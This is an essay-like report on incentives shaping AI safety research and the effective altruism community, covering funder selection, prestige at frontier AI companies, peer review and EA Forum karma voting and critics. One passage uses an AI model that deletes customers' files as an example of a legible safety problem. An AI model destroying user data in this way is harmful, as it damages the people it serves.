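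Wentworth puts much of the blame on recruitment. He says EA student clubs supply the field with ordinary science and engineering undergraduates from ordinary universities, but progress on the central problems takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc. He would recruit physicists and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing one. The reviewer says he is wrong about checkable facts, including the technical background of people in MATS, the largest fellowship described earlier. Neither gives figures. MATS is too selective for its fellows to be typical undergraduates, but that doesn't mean they have the skill of a postdoc.

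Selection by funders is only part of the essay's explanation. Wentworth also imagines Carol, who reaches the hard part of her problem, sees no way to start, and within seconds turns to something easier. She justifies the switch afterwards, and because her friends treat the work as useful, she feels no need to question it. Friends' esteem can therefore keep someone on a topic as effectively as a grant. Wentworth admits that this account is speculative. It is also hard to test, because he treats researchers' defences of their work as rationalizations, so almost nothing they said could count as evidence against it.

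Readers who judged from experience reached opposite conclusions. One had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over two years and thought the vast majority worked on comfortable problems. Another thought that about 90% of the alignment researchers he knew did work that looked good for the main problem. This second reader was close to several established non-profits and less confident about academia and training programmes, so both could be right about the people they knew.

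Funders could test the selection model on their own records by comparing how often they renew grants on different topics. MATS could do the same with its funded extensions.

### Copying admired researchers

Esteem can also attract people to a topic before any funder has judged their results. In a 2026 discussion of Richard Ngo's *What just happened?*, a series of essays on the recent history of alignment research, one commenter said that junior researchers took up AI control because Redwood Research was working on it. AI control tries to stop an AI system from doing damage even if nobody can trust it. Redwood's reasons for working on it depended on the strategic situation at the time. The commenter thought that many of the juniors didn't understand those reasons and largely wasted their effort.

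The commenter thought small grants and short training programmes made this worse, because juniors felt they had to start building things by the third day. It would have been better for them to read for six weeks and then spend two weeks writing proposals for experiments that companies could run. The commenter suspected that mentors would have welcomed this and that the juniors were afraid to suggest it, which would mean they were competing to show output that nobody had demanded.

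Vaughan thought people followed the consensus because they wanted acceptance, whereas the commenter thought they copied the most admired researchers because nobody in the field was giving directions. The admired researchers preferred to work on their own projects.

### Legible and illegible problems

Problems that are hard for outsiders to see aren't always hard to work on. In 2025 Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, distinguished legible safety problems from illegible ones. In the discussion of Ngo's essay, Raemon explained that a problem is more legible the easier it is to understand, and that AI companies are naturally motivated to solve only the legible ones. For example, the head of a company will quickly grasp what is wrong with a model that deletes customers' files. A flaw in how a much more capable system would form its goals is harder to explain and doesn't lose the company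 any customers today.

In hiring, "legible" described the work rather than the problem. A researcher can do legible work on an illegible problem, for example by proving a theorem about it, but one who wants recognition has reason to choose a problem that employers and funders already understand.

Raemon concluded that solving legible problems early may achieve little. Sooner or later an AI system causes a public incident, executives and politicians notice, and researchers get concrete examples to study. If safety researchers help companies reach that point sooner, they have less time beforehand to think about the illegible problems, and the time afterwards stays about the same. On this view, research that is useful to the companies may even do harm.

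Another commenter objected that Raemon treats two thresholds as one. A problem may be clear enough for a company to want to fix it, but not clear enough for governments and competitors to agree to pause until it is fixed. Early work on such a problem could still matter, because the pause might never happen. The commenter accepted a weaker conclusion, that a researcher adds less by working on legible problems than it seems and can do a lot of good by making other problems legible. This conclusion is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on predicting when the world would pause.

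People who choose not to pursue or publish ideas for making AI more capable get even less recognition than those who study obscure problems. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, commented on Ngo's essay that in early 2023 his group had discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them scratchpads to think in. The group published none of this and returned to its theoretical research. Kulveit thought it would probably have become larger, richer and better known if it had pursued those ideas. Instead it had trouble keeping staff and raising money until 2026, when its funding increased.

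It is difficult to reward people for what they didn't do, as Kulveit acknowledged, because anyone can claim to have held back. One commenter suggested publishing a hash of each dangerous idea. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it lets the author prove later that they had written the text. Another commenter had considered this but decided against it, because showing that an idea was any good would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments, and someone who doesn't intend to pursue the idea has better uses for their time.

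### Forums and peer review as judges of research

Academic fields rely on peer review, in which specialists assess a paper before publication. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a news report based largely on interviews with researchers, explains why much of AI safety does without it. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, which Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research considers a very long time at the frontier of AI. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them now use ChatGPT to do their reviews that a major machine learning conference has condemned the practice. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years may also not want to spend months on a paper.

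Machine learning researchers in general post papers online before review, so AI safety researchers are less unusual in doing this than they may seem. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter beforehand. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum can also offer quick, detailed discussion that academic venues rarely provide.

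The case for fast self-publication is strong when readers can check the work themselves. If a researcher publishes an experiment with its code, a sceptic can rerun it within days, and formal review adds less. Readers can't test a long conceptual argument this way, so they may rely on the author's reputation, impressive mathematics or a catchy new term. Reputation can sway peer reviewers too, as a committee showed when it rejected an unsigned paper by Lord Rayleigh, but a journal can at least hide the author's name.

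According to Transformer, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, believes that unsupported claims on LessWrong, such as the claim that AIs will be rational agents, lead established academics to think the forum's members know far less than they think they do. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside academia gave him for not publishing in machine learning venues. Some didn't know how to write such papers, and some were busy or didn't want to. Others said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

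If a researcher writes only for colleagues, the people who judge the work are also likely to be the people who recommend its author for jobs and grants. Favourable opinions from a forum, a referee and a funder may then all come from the same circle, which makes them weaker evidence of quality than three independent opinions. The Alignment Forum's entry rules tend to keep the circle small, since new members have to earn the trust of existing ones, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

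Researchers who analysed AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, found that it spreads and sustains its ideas by four means: forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They examined neighbouring communities, such as AI ethics, in less depth. Most academic specialities have their own meetings, journals and prizes, so the analysis can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields.

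Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a model computes its answers by examining its internal parts. The field's popularity is a useful test of whether academia resists fashion better. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the field misguided and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Academic language researchers complained that newcomers ignored mainstream venues and reinvented old methods. But the publication Transformer quotes two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, on why their colleagues joined in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." University researchers evidently respond to money and student demand too.

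Transformer concludes that the field gained speed but lost some scrutiny and public trust. It discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also pays for much of AI safety, so it had little financial reason to exaggerate. A researcher can get some of the benefits of both speed and review by posting a result immediately and submitting it for review later, though writing a proper paper takes time.

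### The pull of the frontier companies

Companies can pay researchers far more than universities can. According to Transformer, the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Krueger told the site that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the best models, although some company employees report having little more access than academics.

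A commenter on LessWrong claimed that more than half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, work at frontier companies. He gave no count, and the weighting makes the claim hard to check because people may judge talent partly by who gets a job at those companies. He worried that the field's beliefs about how hard alignment is, and how well it is going, come largely from the companies' incentives. He wondered whether the world would be better off if several older disciplines had studied AI risk separately. They would probably have reasoned less well about it, but they would have been harder for the companies to influence.

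Companies can influence a field without changing anybody's mind. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build human-level AI and needs a safety strategy. He meets two respected thinkers, one who believes that racing and safety are incompatible and another whose views leave some room for racing. The executive adopts the second thinker's views, which become the company's official position and gain influence in the field.

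Ngo, who worked at Google DeepMind and then OpenAI, argues that prestige also changes what people believe. The alignment community planned to advance safety faster than capabilities. Whether a project does this depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe, so someone who wants a well-paid, admired job can usually find an argument that the work helps. Ngo says prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

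His history covers three companies. At OpenAI, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Some also joined WebGPT, a project to let a model browse the internet, because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch brought billions of dollars into AI. At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had come from OpenAI, helped start the company's first large language model. Anthropic presented its first paper, on building a general language assistant, as alignment research.

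Ngo is especially critical of arguments about an "overhang", meaning unused computing power or ideas that could later cause a sudden jump in capability. Some safety researchers reasoned that using these up early would make later progress slower and safer. He objects that people applied this reasoning to algorithms, investment and other inputs in turn, until little remained that could slow progress later.

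A commenter thought Ngo had misunderstood the argument. Suppose early work brings dangerous AI systems in 2030 instead of 2034, but with fewer chips available, so going from nearly dangerous to dangerous takes two years instead of one. People then have less time overall but more time with systems worth studying. Reasonable people can disagree about whether that is a good trade. Ngo's point about prestige still holds, because this disagreement gives researchers plenty of room to reach the answer that suits their careers.

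### Objections to Ngo's account

Ngo's testimony is strong evidence about his own motives. He mostly infers other people's motives from the weakness of their arguments, and he got at least one detail wrong. He had accused Dario Amodei, who led the research at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, of being unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with scale. Ngo withdrew the claim after readers pointed to evidence that its publication had been delayed by about six months.

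Some career moves don't fit Ngo's explanation well. Paul Christiano, whose ideas did much to justify the work on RLHF, left OpenAI to do theoretical research at a small non-profit, and Jacob Hilton later moved there too. Ngo replied that the benefits of working at a company diminish after a few years, and that his claim was mainly about why people join and how they come to do what their colleagues approve of. This may be true, but then neither staying nor leaving would be evidence against his explanation.

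Honest disagreement could also explain much of what Ngo describes. Someone who expects AI systems to do most future alignment research has less reason to fear more capable systems. Another commenter pointed out that many of the people Ngo criticises accepted that they would speed up AI and thought other benefits would outweigh the harm. To show that their reasoning failed, he would have to compare those benefits with the harm. Ngo declined because he thinks nobody can estimate such things reliably. He changed his mind a little when he learned that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, had praised a follow-up to OpenAI's first paper on RLHF, and he conceded that the work might have been a reasonable bet at the time.

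In the same discussion, a co-author of the paper *Safetywashing* reported that about half of the safety benchmarks his team tested were highly correlated with general capability. Scores on such a benchmark rise as models improve, whether or not anyone has worked on safety. A researcher who chooses one can expect visible progress, so the finding fits both Wentworth's model and Ngo's complaint that the line between safety and capabilities research has blurred. But the correlation doesn't make the research useless, since a more capable model may be safer in some respects.

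People also disagree about how much esteem a company job brings. One commenter on Ngo's essay searched YouTube and found many appearances by Ngo but only a couple by Scott Garrabrant, a theorist who had kept away from the companies. Others replied that Garrabrant's work is very technical, and that several people who never worked at a company get plenty of attention. An organiser of private events said that in his circle a job at an AI company, especially on capabilities, badly damages a person's reputation. Another commenter thought this was true around LessWrong but not in the wider EA professional world. Which choice a newcomer sees as prestigious may therefore depend on whom they meet first.

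### The case for safety work inside companies

Sam Marks leads a team at Anthropic that studies scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Replying to Ngo, he agreed that alignment research had made AI more profitable and so sped up its development. But he thought this was close to inevitable, because many of the faults that annoy customers are alignment problems, and research on deeper problems will often fix them too.

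Marks also objected that many people discuss AI safety as if its current state were as bad as it could be. He argued that current systems could do much more damage but mostly don't, and that safeguards help somewhat. Developers can also read much of a model's reasoning in ordinary language, which might not have been possible with a different kind of AI. If safety depends on using each generation of systems to help make the next one safe, small improvements at every stage are valuable. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of this to luck.

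Company researchers can also try safety methods on real products. Marks thinks this helps them notice simple improvements that outsiders miss, and gives them the practical experience to introduce new safeguards quickly. A different commenter argued that it would be disastrous if everyone who feared AI resigned, because the people who build it largely determine how carefully it is built.

Marks thought it very unlikely that a person who wants to improve the world should work on speeding up their favourite AI company. He also saw little value in joining a company to gain political influence inside it, because he expected employees to lose influence as AI takes over more of the research. He listed better options, including safety teams at AI companies, the British and American government institutes that test AI, and non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research. He advised candidates to discuss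 an offer with thoughtful people outside the companies, because staff may present the evidence selectively.

Marks also acknowledged drawbacks to working at a company. A safety researcher adds less by doing work that researchers who aren't motivated by safety could do. He also publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his work would help competitors and he would have to argue with colleagues before releasing it. Outsiders who judge the field by published work see less and less of what company researchers do, so they have to rely more on reputation.

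### Criticism by employees

Ngo argues that an extreme fear of publicly criticising powerful people kept weak arguments in circulation. His most persuasive example is that he had strongly downvoted an old post on the subject, which he discovered when he reread it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. He also wrote that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to push the frontier of AI.

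Company rules account for some of the silence. Someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalled that researchers asked about the risk of human extinction were expected to dismiss it as science-fiction alarmism. It took months of internal argument to relax this, and the resistance came from middle layers of the organisation, not from the top. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. Researchers avoided some projects because they expected trouble publishing them. Another former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

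Researchers who say nothing in public may have objected in private. A researcher who had worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI commented on Ngo's essay that he had told everyone involved at the time that the safety argument for WebGPT was obviously poor. Because outsiders never heard his objections, they could not give him credit for them or consider them when deciding whether to trust the company.

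In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatures are evidence that employees sometimes speak up publicly, but only weak evidence that they would dissent at some risk to themselves, because Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter and their staff could sign it without contradicting their employers. Employees publicly criticising a decision that their company is defending would be better evidence.

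Ngo's main example of an insider who did this is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and then warned publicly about the risks. Kulveit replied that the case also illustrates the problem, since people listened to Kokotajlo partly because he had worked at OpenAI, and someone with the foresight never to join would have struggled to get noticed. Ngo accepted that this partly applies to him too, since he now recommends independence while having the money and prestige he gained at OpenAI.

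Refusing a job at an AI company earns researchers little status, partly because outsiders can't easily tell who has refused one. Suppose that of 100 researchers outside the companies, 10 have turned down a job at one on principle and 90 could never have got one. An observer who can't tell them apart will give each a 10% chance of having refused. A researcher who resigns, however, has shown that a company wanted them and that they were willing to leave. Those who refuse could publicise their offers, but few do, and outsiders can verify a job more easily than an offer.

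## Voting and criticism on the EA Forum

Someone who turns down a company job on principle, or thinks a funder has made a mistake, can explain why on the EA Forum. Other members' votes largely determine how many people read the explanation. Votes also change the author's karma, and a well-received post can get its author noticed by employers and grant-makers.

### How karma works

Readers can vote a post or comment up or down, with either a normal or a strong vote. The score is the sum of these votes, and the same points count towards the author's karma. Votes from users with more karma count for more, on a scale set out in the EA Forum's *Vote strength*.

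| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |

The maximum vote weight of 16 requires 500,000 karma. When a commenter looked up the site's leading users some years ago, the highest total was 16,729.

A post's place on the front page depends on its score and its age. A simplified rule of this kind would be

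$$\text{rank} = \frac{\text{score}}{\text{age in hours} + 2}$$

Under this rule, a post with 20 points after two hours would tie with one that had 130 points after a day. The Forum's exact formula may differ, but any such rule makes early points count for more than late ones. Authors supply some early points themselves. *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* describes a co-authored post that started with 8 or 9 points because the site automatically added a strong upvote from each author.

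Comments also have an agreement vote, which affects neither their position nor anyone's karma, so a reader can mark a comment as wrong but worth reading. The Forum's guidelines ask people to give strong upvotes to things that will help others do good, and not to use karma votes to show agreement. In *Will Aldred's Shortform*, Aldred polled users on whether they follow these guidelines. He admitted that the guidelines are hard to find and that users get no feedback when their votes break them.

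### Three veterans against twenty newcomers

Take a post that 20 newcomers like and three veterans dislike. Each newcomer has 50 karma and each veteran has 10,000.

| How they vote | Newcomers | Veterans | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes normally | +20 | −6 | +14 |
| Only the veterans vote strongly | +20 | −27 | −7 |
| Everyone votes strongly | +40 | −27 | +13 |

In the second row, 87% of the voters like the post, but its score is negative and few other people will see it. The veterans win because only they used strong votes. A commenter named Jason made the same point under *Poll* (Howard, 2025), which asked whether people with more karma should have more powerful votes. Jason imagined three strong downvotes of 9, 8 and 7 against nine normal upvotes of 2 each, which gives −6. The nine upvoters could respond with strong votes, but they can't see that a few people are overriding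 them.

Jason suggested counting at most a third of the votes on each side as strong when the site decides whether to hide something. The three downvotes would then be worth 9, 2 and 2, for a score of +5. He also wanted the site to hide a post only if clearly more people had voted against it than for it, much as parliaments require more than a bare majority to end a debate.

### Arguments about weighted votes

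Weighted voting protects the Forum from people who open several accounts or send their friends to vote. Someone with a new account has one point to give, and earning a heavy vote takes months of writing things that other members like. Weighting also limits the influence of crowds who arrive when a topic gets into the news. Toby Tremlett, who helps moderate the site, wrote under Howard's poll that weighted votes are part of what makes moderation sustainable. He usually agrees with members when they vote a post below zero, and he thinks that people with high karma tend to be good judges of what belongs on the Forum.

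The commenter titotal doubted that moderation needs this help, because the Forum gets only about ten posts and 30 comments on a typical day, and volunteers moderate a much busier Reddit forum about spreadsheets. Jason replied that a spreadsheet forum doesn't have scandals like the ones that bring hundreds of angry people to the EA Forum at once.

Critics of weighted voting mainly worry that it entrenches the views of early members. *Revisiting the karma system* argues that the most active users are probably also the most committed EAs, so their favourite ideas would get extra attention even if all votes were equal. *Please don't vote brigade* includes an objection that popularity on the Forum is a poor proxy for expertise. For example, an epidemiologist who has just joined can give only one point to a post about epidemics.

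The scale adds only slightly to a majority's advantage among established members. Suppose two factions of 67 and 33 people upvote only their own side's posts. With equal votes, the majority's posts score about 2.03 times as much as the minority's. If each member of the majority then accumulates 10,000 karma and each member of the minority 5,000, their strong votes are worth 9 and 8, and the ratio rises to about 2.28. If vote weight were proportional to karma, the ratio would be about 4.06 and would keep growing. The current scale does, however, leave a large gap between established members and newcomers.

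Several defenders of weighted voting argued from experience. Abraham Rowe had posted unpopular opinions and thought that well-reasoned ones still attracted plenty of upvotes. He expected there would be more signs by now if weighting had entrenched the old guard. But Bob Jacobs pointed out that people who dislike the system tend to leave, as he largely had, so a poll of current users will overstate support for it. Others compared the Forum with the EA section of Reddit, where all votes count equally. One commenter found the discussion there worse, but that may be because Reddit also has fewer committed members.

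The Forum's staff could get better evidence by recalculating past scores as if every vote had been worth one point, then checking whether the weighted or equal-vote scores better predict which posts members still value years later. If the equal-vote scores did as well, the case for weighting would depend on how much abuse it prevents.

### What earns karma

Posts about the movement itself have the widest audience. In 2022 all ten of the Forum's highest-scoring posts were about the EA community, although community posts as a whole received less than a third of all karma. Forum staff attributed the high scores to more people feeling able to vote on such posts. A post about an error in a malaria trial interests some readers, and fewer can judge it, but nearly everyone has an opinion on how the movement spends its money. Most votes are upvotes, so a post that more people vote on usually scores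 higher. Suppose 200 people can judge one post and 40 can judge another. If half of each group votes, 90% of the votes are upvotes, and each vote is worth one point, the first post scores 80 and the second 16, even though readers think equally well of both.

Subject matter can therefore outweigh quality even if every voter is honest. The list of top posts also gives visitors, and authors deciding what to write next, a misleading impression of what members care about.

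*Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* examined about 5,000 posts from 2014 to March 2021. The average score rose, partly because the site introduced heavier votes in late 2018. The analysis measured controversy with a formula borrowed from Reddit:

$$\text{controversy} = (\text{upvotes} + \text{downvotes})^{\,b}$$

Here $b$ is the smaller of the two vote counts divided by the larger. A post with 50 upvotes and 10 downvotes scores 2.3, while one with 50 of each scores 100. Average controversy peaked in 2016 and 2018 and then fell. Many of the most controversial posts criticised organisations, norms or particular people, but so did several of the best-received ones. Forum voters evidently don't mark posts down just for being critical, but the analysis can't show whether they judge criticism more harshly than praise of the same quality.

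It is harder to test whether karma tracks usefulness. *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma?* compared the scores of eight prize-winning posts with the researcher Nuño Sempere's estimates of their impact. The correlation was about 0.46, but with so few posts it would have needed to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant. Because all eight posts had won prizes, the correlation is also a poor guide to the whole site.

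Karma could not easily reflect large differences in value even if it ranked posts correctly. On Sempere's scale, a particularly valuable paper is worth as much as 100 excellent blog posts. If an excellent blog post got 50 points, the paper would need 5,000, and the Forum may not have enough voters for that. In the discussion of the analysis, Brad West said that unfamiliar ideas take more effort to read, so he expected them to get fewer votes than familiar subjects such as AI safety.

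### The effect of an early vote

Readers can see a comment's score before they vote on it, and the score may influence them. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested this on a social news site in *Social Influence Bias* (2013). Over five months, they gave about 4,000 new comments an artificial upvote and about 2,000 an artificial downvote. The rest of the roughly 101,000 comments were the control group. Because they assigned the votes at random, the comments in each group should have been equally good on average.

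The first person to see a comment with an artificial upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it. For example, if 50 in 1,000 first viewers would otherwise have upvoted it, 66 would now do so. These comments ended up with scores 25% higher on average than the control group's. An artificial downvote also led to more downvotes, but other readers responded with extra upvotes, and the final scores were no different from the control group's.

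Muchnik and colleagues detected herding in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in discussions of economics or information technology. Arguments about the EA community are probably more like arguments about politics than questions about software, so herding may be strongest in the discussions where criticism appears.

The experiment probably understates some effects of early votes on the Forum. The news site didn't sort comments by score, so the artificial vote could only affect readers' opinions. On the Forum, an early upvote also moves a post up the page, where more people see it. An early downvote may do lasting harm because the people who would have corrected it never see the post. A veteran's strong vote can also count nine times as much as the single vote in the experiment. But Forum members tend to read long posts slowly and may be less easily swayed.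 Nobody has repeated the experiment there, so the 25% figure is only evidence that such an effect is likely.

### "Democratising Risk"

The best-known dispute about how the movement treats its critics began in December 2021, when Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, published *Democratising Risk*, a paper about the study of threats to humanity's survival. They argued that the field relied on a "techno-utopian" outlook that few people share, and that a small group with unusual values shouldn't decide which risks everybody else has to take. They wanted a wider range of methods and more democratic control.

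Cremer and Kemp wrote in a Forum post published with their paper that they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some people who read drafts had tried to stop them from publishing it, largely for fear of offending funders. Senior scholars had told them privately that anyone who criticised central figures in EA might lose access to EA funding. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether this fear was justified, but argued that a field is not free if people in it have it.

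Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, replied that he was sorry they had been through this and that he would be keen to fund thorough criticism of EA. Other readers thought the paper misdescribed the views it attacked. Some of the people who advised against publication may also have thought the arguments were poor, which is a normal objection from a colleague, but advising against publication because funders might withdraw their money is much less normal.

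This fear can persist even if no funder would ever punish criticism. A researcher who lives on an $80,000 grant and thinks there is a 5% chance that criticising the funder would end it faces an expected cost of $4,000, and gains little if the criticism is right. It makes sense to stay silent, so nobody finds out whether the true chance is 5% or zero. In Spence's model, employers' mistaken beliefs about applicants can last for the same reason.

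### The 2022 criticism contest

In June 2022, organisers connected with CEA announced a contest for criticism of EA, offering $100,000 in prizes. They received 341 entries and gave $120,000 to 31 of them. The top prizes went to work on GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model, a review of a well-known forecast of AI progress, and an essay on population ethics (the theory of how to value the creation of new people).

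The judges also rewarded criticism of powerful organisations. One prize went to Sempere's critical review of the roughly $200 million Open Philanthropy spent on criminal justice reform. Another went to an anonymous writer who had examined CEA's community-building work. These awards count against the claim that the movement tolerates only harmless objections. But none of the top three entries proposed changing who controls the movement's money, a change Cremer and Kemp had wanted.

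One losing entry, written under the name Sven Rone, argued that the movement had a conflict of interest because it depended on Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed in November 2022, about two months after the contest closed, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Singling out one of 341 entries with hindsight is unfair to the judges, and the entry did not predict fraud, but the case does show that collecting criticism is easier than recognising which criticism matters most.

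It is hard to name a decision that the contest changed. Criticism had a clearer effect at GiveWell in the same period. After the Happier Lives Institute, a research group, criticised its estimates for deworming programmes, GiveWell accepted that there was a problem, paid the critics a prize, and launched its own contest for people who could change its mind about its calculations. A charity evaluator can correct an estimate and publish the difference, but nobody has a comparable procedure for deciding whether a whole movement gives its donors too much power.

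### "Doing EA Better"

In January 2023, about ten people published a long post called *Doing EA Better* under the name ConcernedEAs. They argued that EA welcomes shallow criticism but resists deep criticism that would require its institutions to change. They proposed dozens of reforms, including giving ordinary members more say over funding. They stayed anonymous because they thought signing could harm their careers, shut them out of EA spaces and end their chances of getting grants. They believed many others agreed but kept quiet for the same reasons.

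Forum voters supported the post, which scored more than 250 points. This is only weak evidence against the authors' complaint, which was about employers and funders. A community can upvote an anonymous critic and still decline to hire one who uses their real name. Some readers replied that the post listed reforms without weighing the downsides of each, and that fear of retaliation isn't evidence that retaliation happens.

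Cremer made a related complaint that month in an article for Vox. Before FTX collapsed, she had proposed reforms that included protection for whistleblowers and less concentrated control over funding, and as far as she knew, nobody had adopted any of them. Her defenders saw this as proof that the movement praises critics and then ignores them. Others replied that EA has no central authority that could adopt such a list, and that donors are entitled to decide how to spend their own money. Both replies have some merit, but a single organisation could still have adopted a whistleblowing policy. Later in 2023, a small working group began to study reforms at EA organisations, including whistleblowing and conflicts of interest. Its work overlaps with Cremer's list, but FTX's collapse is at least as likely to have prompted it as her proposals were.

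### Documented and feared retaliation

These accounts give more evidence for some harms than for others. Cremer and Kemp reported from their own experience that people tried to stop publication and that working relationships broke down. Other people had only raised the possibility that they would lose funding. ConcernedEAs also described a risk and didn't name a grant that a funder had refused because of criticism, although naming one might have revealed who they were.

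In a comment on Howard's poll, Jacobs described something closer to retaliation, on a smaller scale. He wrote that when he argued against "human biodiversity", a label for claims about innate differences between races, people also voted down his older posts, which reduced his karma and therefore the weight of his own votes. Votes are anonymous, so he couldn't prove who had done it or why. Another member replied that the Forum bans people for mass-downvoting a user, and that administrators can look up votes when they suspect it. Jacobs answered that a few hostile votes would never arouse suspicion, and that people have a reason to cast them because karma confers voting power.

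Retaliation by a funder would be harder to see. Funders reject most applicants and often give no reason, so a critic who is turned down can't tell whether the criticism had anything to do with it. The lack of documented cases is therefore only limited evidence against retaliation. Large funders could check for it by comparing how often they renew grants to people who have criticised them and to similar people who haven't.

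### Moving community posts off the front page

In early 2023 the Forum tried to remedy the popularity of community posts by moving them into a separate section of the front page. Lizka, Stenlund and colleagues (2023) reported the results after about a month in *Design changes & the community section*, drawing on at least 20 interviews and 45 survey responses, which were overwhelmingly positive. Engagement fell by 8% on community posts and by 7% across the whole Forum.

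One commenter pointed out that a before-and-after comparison can't identify the cause. The two figures are so close that the section may have had almost no effect on how much people read community posts. A second reader noticed a tension in the report between users, who were glad to spend less time on posts they regretted reading, and staff, who were glad that people were reading them about as much as before. The team replied that testing the whole redesign on half of its users would have been too much work.

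A former Forum staff member recalled in *The 'community' tag is problematic* that she had worried the section would suppress useful criticism. Much criticism of EA organisations counts as a community post, so making these posts less visible affects critics more than most authors. Lizka and colleagues thought this hadn't happened, and pointed to the 159 comments on a discussion of a critical *Time* article. But people will read about a scandal in a national magazine wherever the link is, so an unknown member's complaint about a small organisation would be a better test.

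In July 2026, *The Featured Page* (Tremlett, 2026) introduced an experimental EA Forum homepage for posts that could change how readers use their time and money. Tremlett expected moderators to choose about six posts a week, which allows good work on narrow subjects to be featured without many votes. The page also includes most posts that reach 100 karma. Tremlett hoped that being featured would bring authors prestige.

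Community posts don't qualify automatically, whatever their score. Tremlett guessed that many critiques of CEA and the Forum would be left out, but that a good argument for funding an alternative organisation could get in. This restriction makes sense for a page about priorities, but it also means that CEA employees decide how prominently to display criticism of CEA. The 100-karma rule is meant to correct for moderators' blind spots, but it doesn't cover most of this criticism. An outside editor who could feature a few community posts a month would reduce the conflict of interest with little downside.

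### Hidden scores and pseudonyms

The herding experiment supports hiding scores while a post is new. Reddit lets moderators temporarily hide the scores of new comments, and some LessWrong readers have used a tool that hides scores and authors' names. If the EA Forum hid scores for the first day, early voters would have to form their own opinions. Readers would lose a quick guide to what is worth their time, but the site could still sort the page by the hidden scores. Voters would then not see the number, though posts near the top would still have an advantage.

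The Forum's software can already show different versions of a page to different users, and its developers have said they underuse this feature. They could hide scores from a random half of readers and compare how the two halves vote. At 30 comments a day, collecting as many comments as Muchnik and colleagues did would take more than nine years. A trial of a few months could detect only a large effect, but a small effect would hardly justify the inconvenience of hiding scores.

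Pseudonyms protect critics more directly, and Forum rules have long allowed them. A moderator wrote in a comment in *What's changing with the new forum* that members may open an account for views they want to post anonymously, provided they don't use it to vote twice or to back up their own opinions. The anonymous review of CEA's work shows that an unnamed critic can win money and attention. It worked because readers could check much of its evidence. But for a claim such as "my manager punished me for objecting", readers have to trust the person who makes it. A trusted third party could help by verifying the writer's job without publishing their name.

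Anonymous critics also give up credit for their posts, since they can't list them on a CV. In a small field, colleagues may still guess who they are from their style or what they know. A pseudonym limits the penalty for criticism but can't help the critic's career. Prizes can help a little, although a one-time contest pays only for criticism that is ready by its deadline. A standing fund with judges from outside the movement would reward critics who find problems at other times.

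### Judging posts a year later

LessWrong has an annual review in which members reconsider posts from the previous year or earlier, once each is about a year old. Members nominate posts, write reviews of them, and then vote. Under one version of the rules, each voter had 500 points, and stronger votes cost disproportionately more:

$$\text{cost of a vote of strength } n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

A vote of strength 1 used 1 point, one of strength 4 used 10, and one of strength 9 used 45, so a voter could give the maximum to only 11 posts. On the EA Forum, strong votes don't use up points, and casting one only requires holding the button a moment longer. People who use strong votes freely therefore have more influence than people who save them for exceptional posts.

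After a year, readers know whether other researchers built on an idea, whether an experiment held up and whether they still remember the post. Their excitement about the original argument has also faded. The EA Forum held a similar review of posts from its first decade. *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma?* cites a comparison by Nathan Young, who found a correlation of 0.47 between posts' ranks in that review and their ranks by karma, with karma adjusted for the rise in scores over time. More than half of the review's top 150 posts were outside the top 371 by karma.

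The review therefore picked out many posts that ordinary voting had not, but the comparison can't show that its choices were better. The two rankings also weren't independent, because a post that did well at the time had more readers who could remember it later. Young gave every post outside the top 371 the same rank of 1,000, so the exact correlation depends on an arbitrary number. Reviewers could reduce the influence of past popularity by reading a random sample of low-scoring posts as well as the nominated ones. A year is also too short to judge a forecast about 2040 or a safety method for systems that don't exist yet.

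### Credit for unseen work

No voting system can reward work that never appears on the Forum. Members have suggested that somebody at CEA look for people who do valuable work without publicising it, write about them and perhaps offer them grants. This would recognise people such as an operations manager who keeps an organisation running, or an employee who talks a colleague out of a bad project. It would also help newcomers see what such people do.

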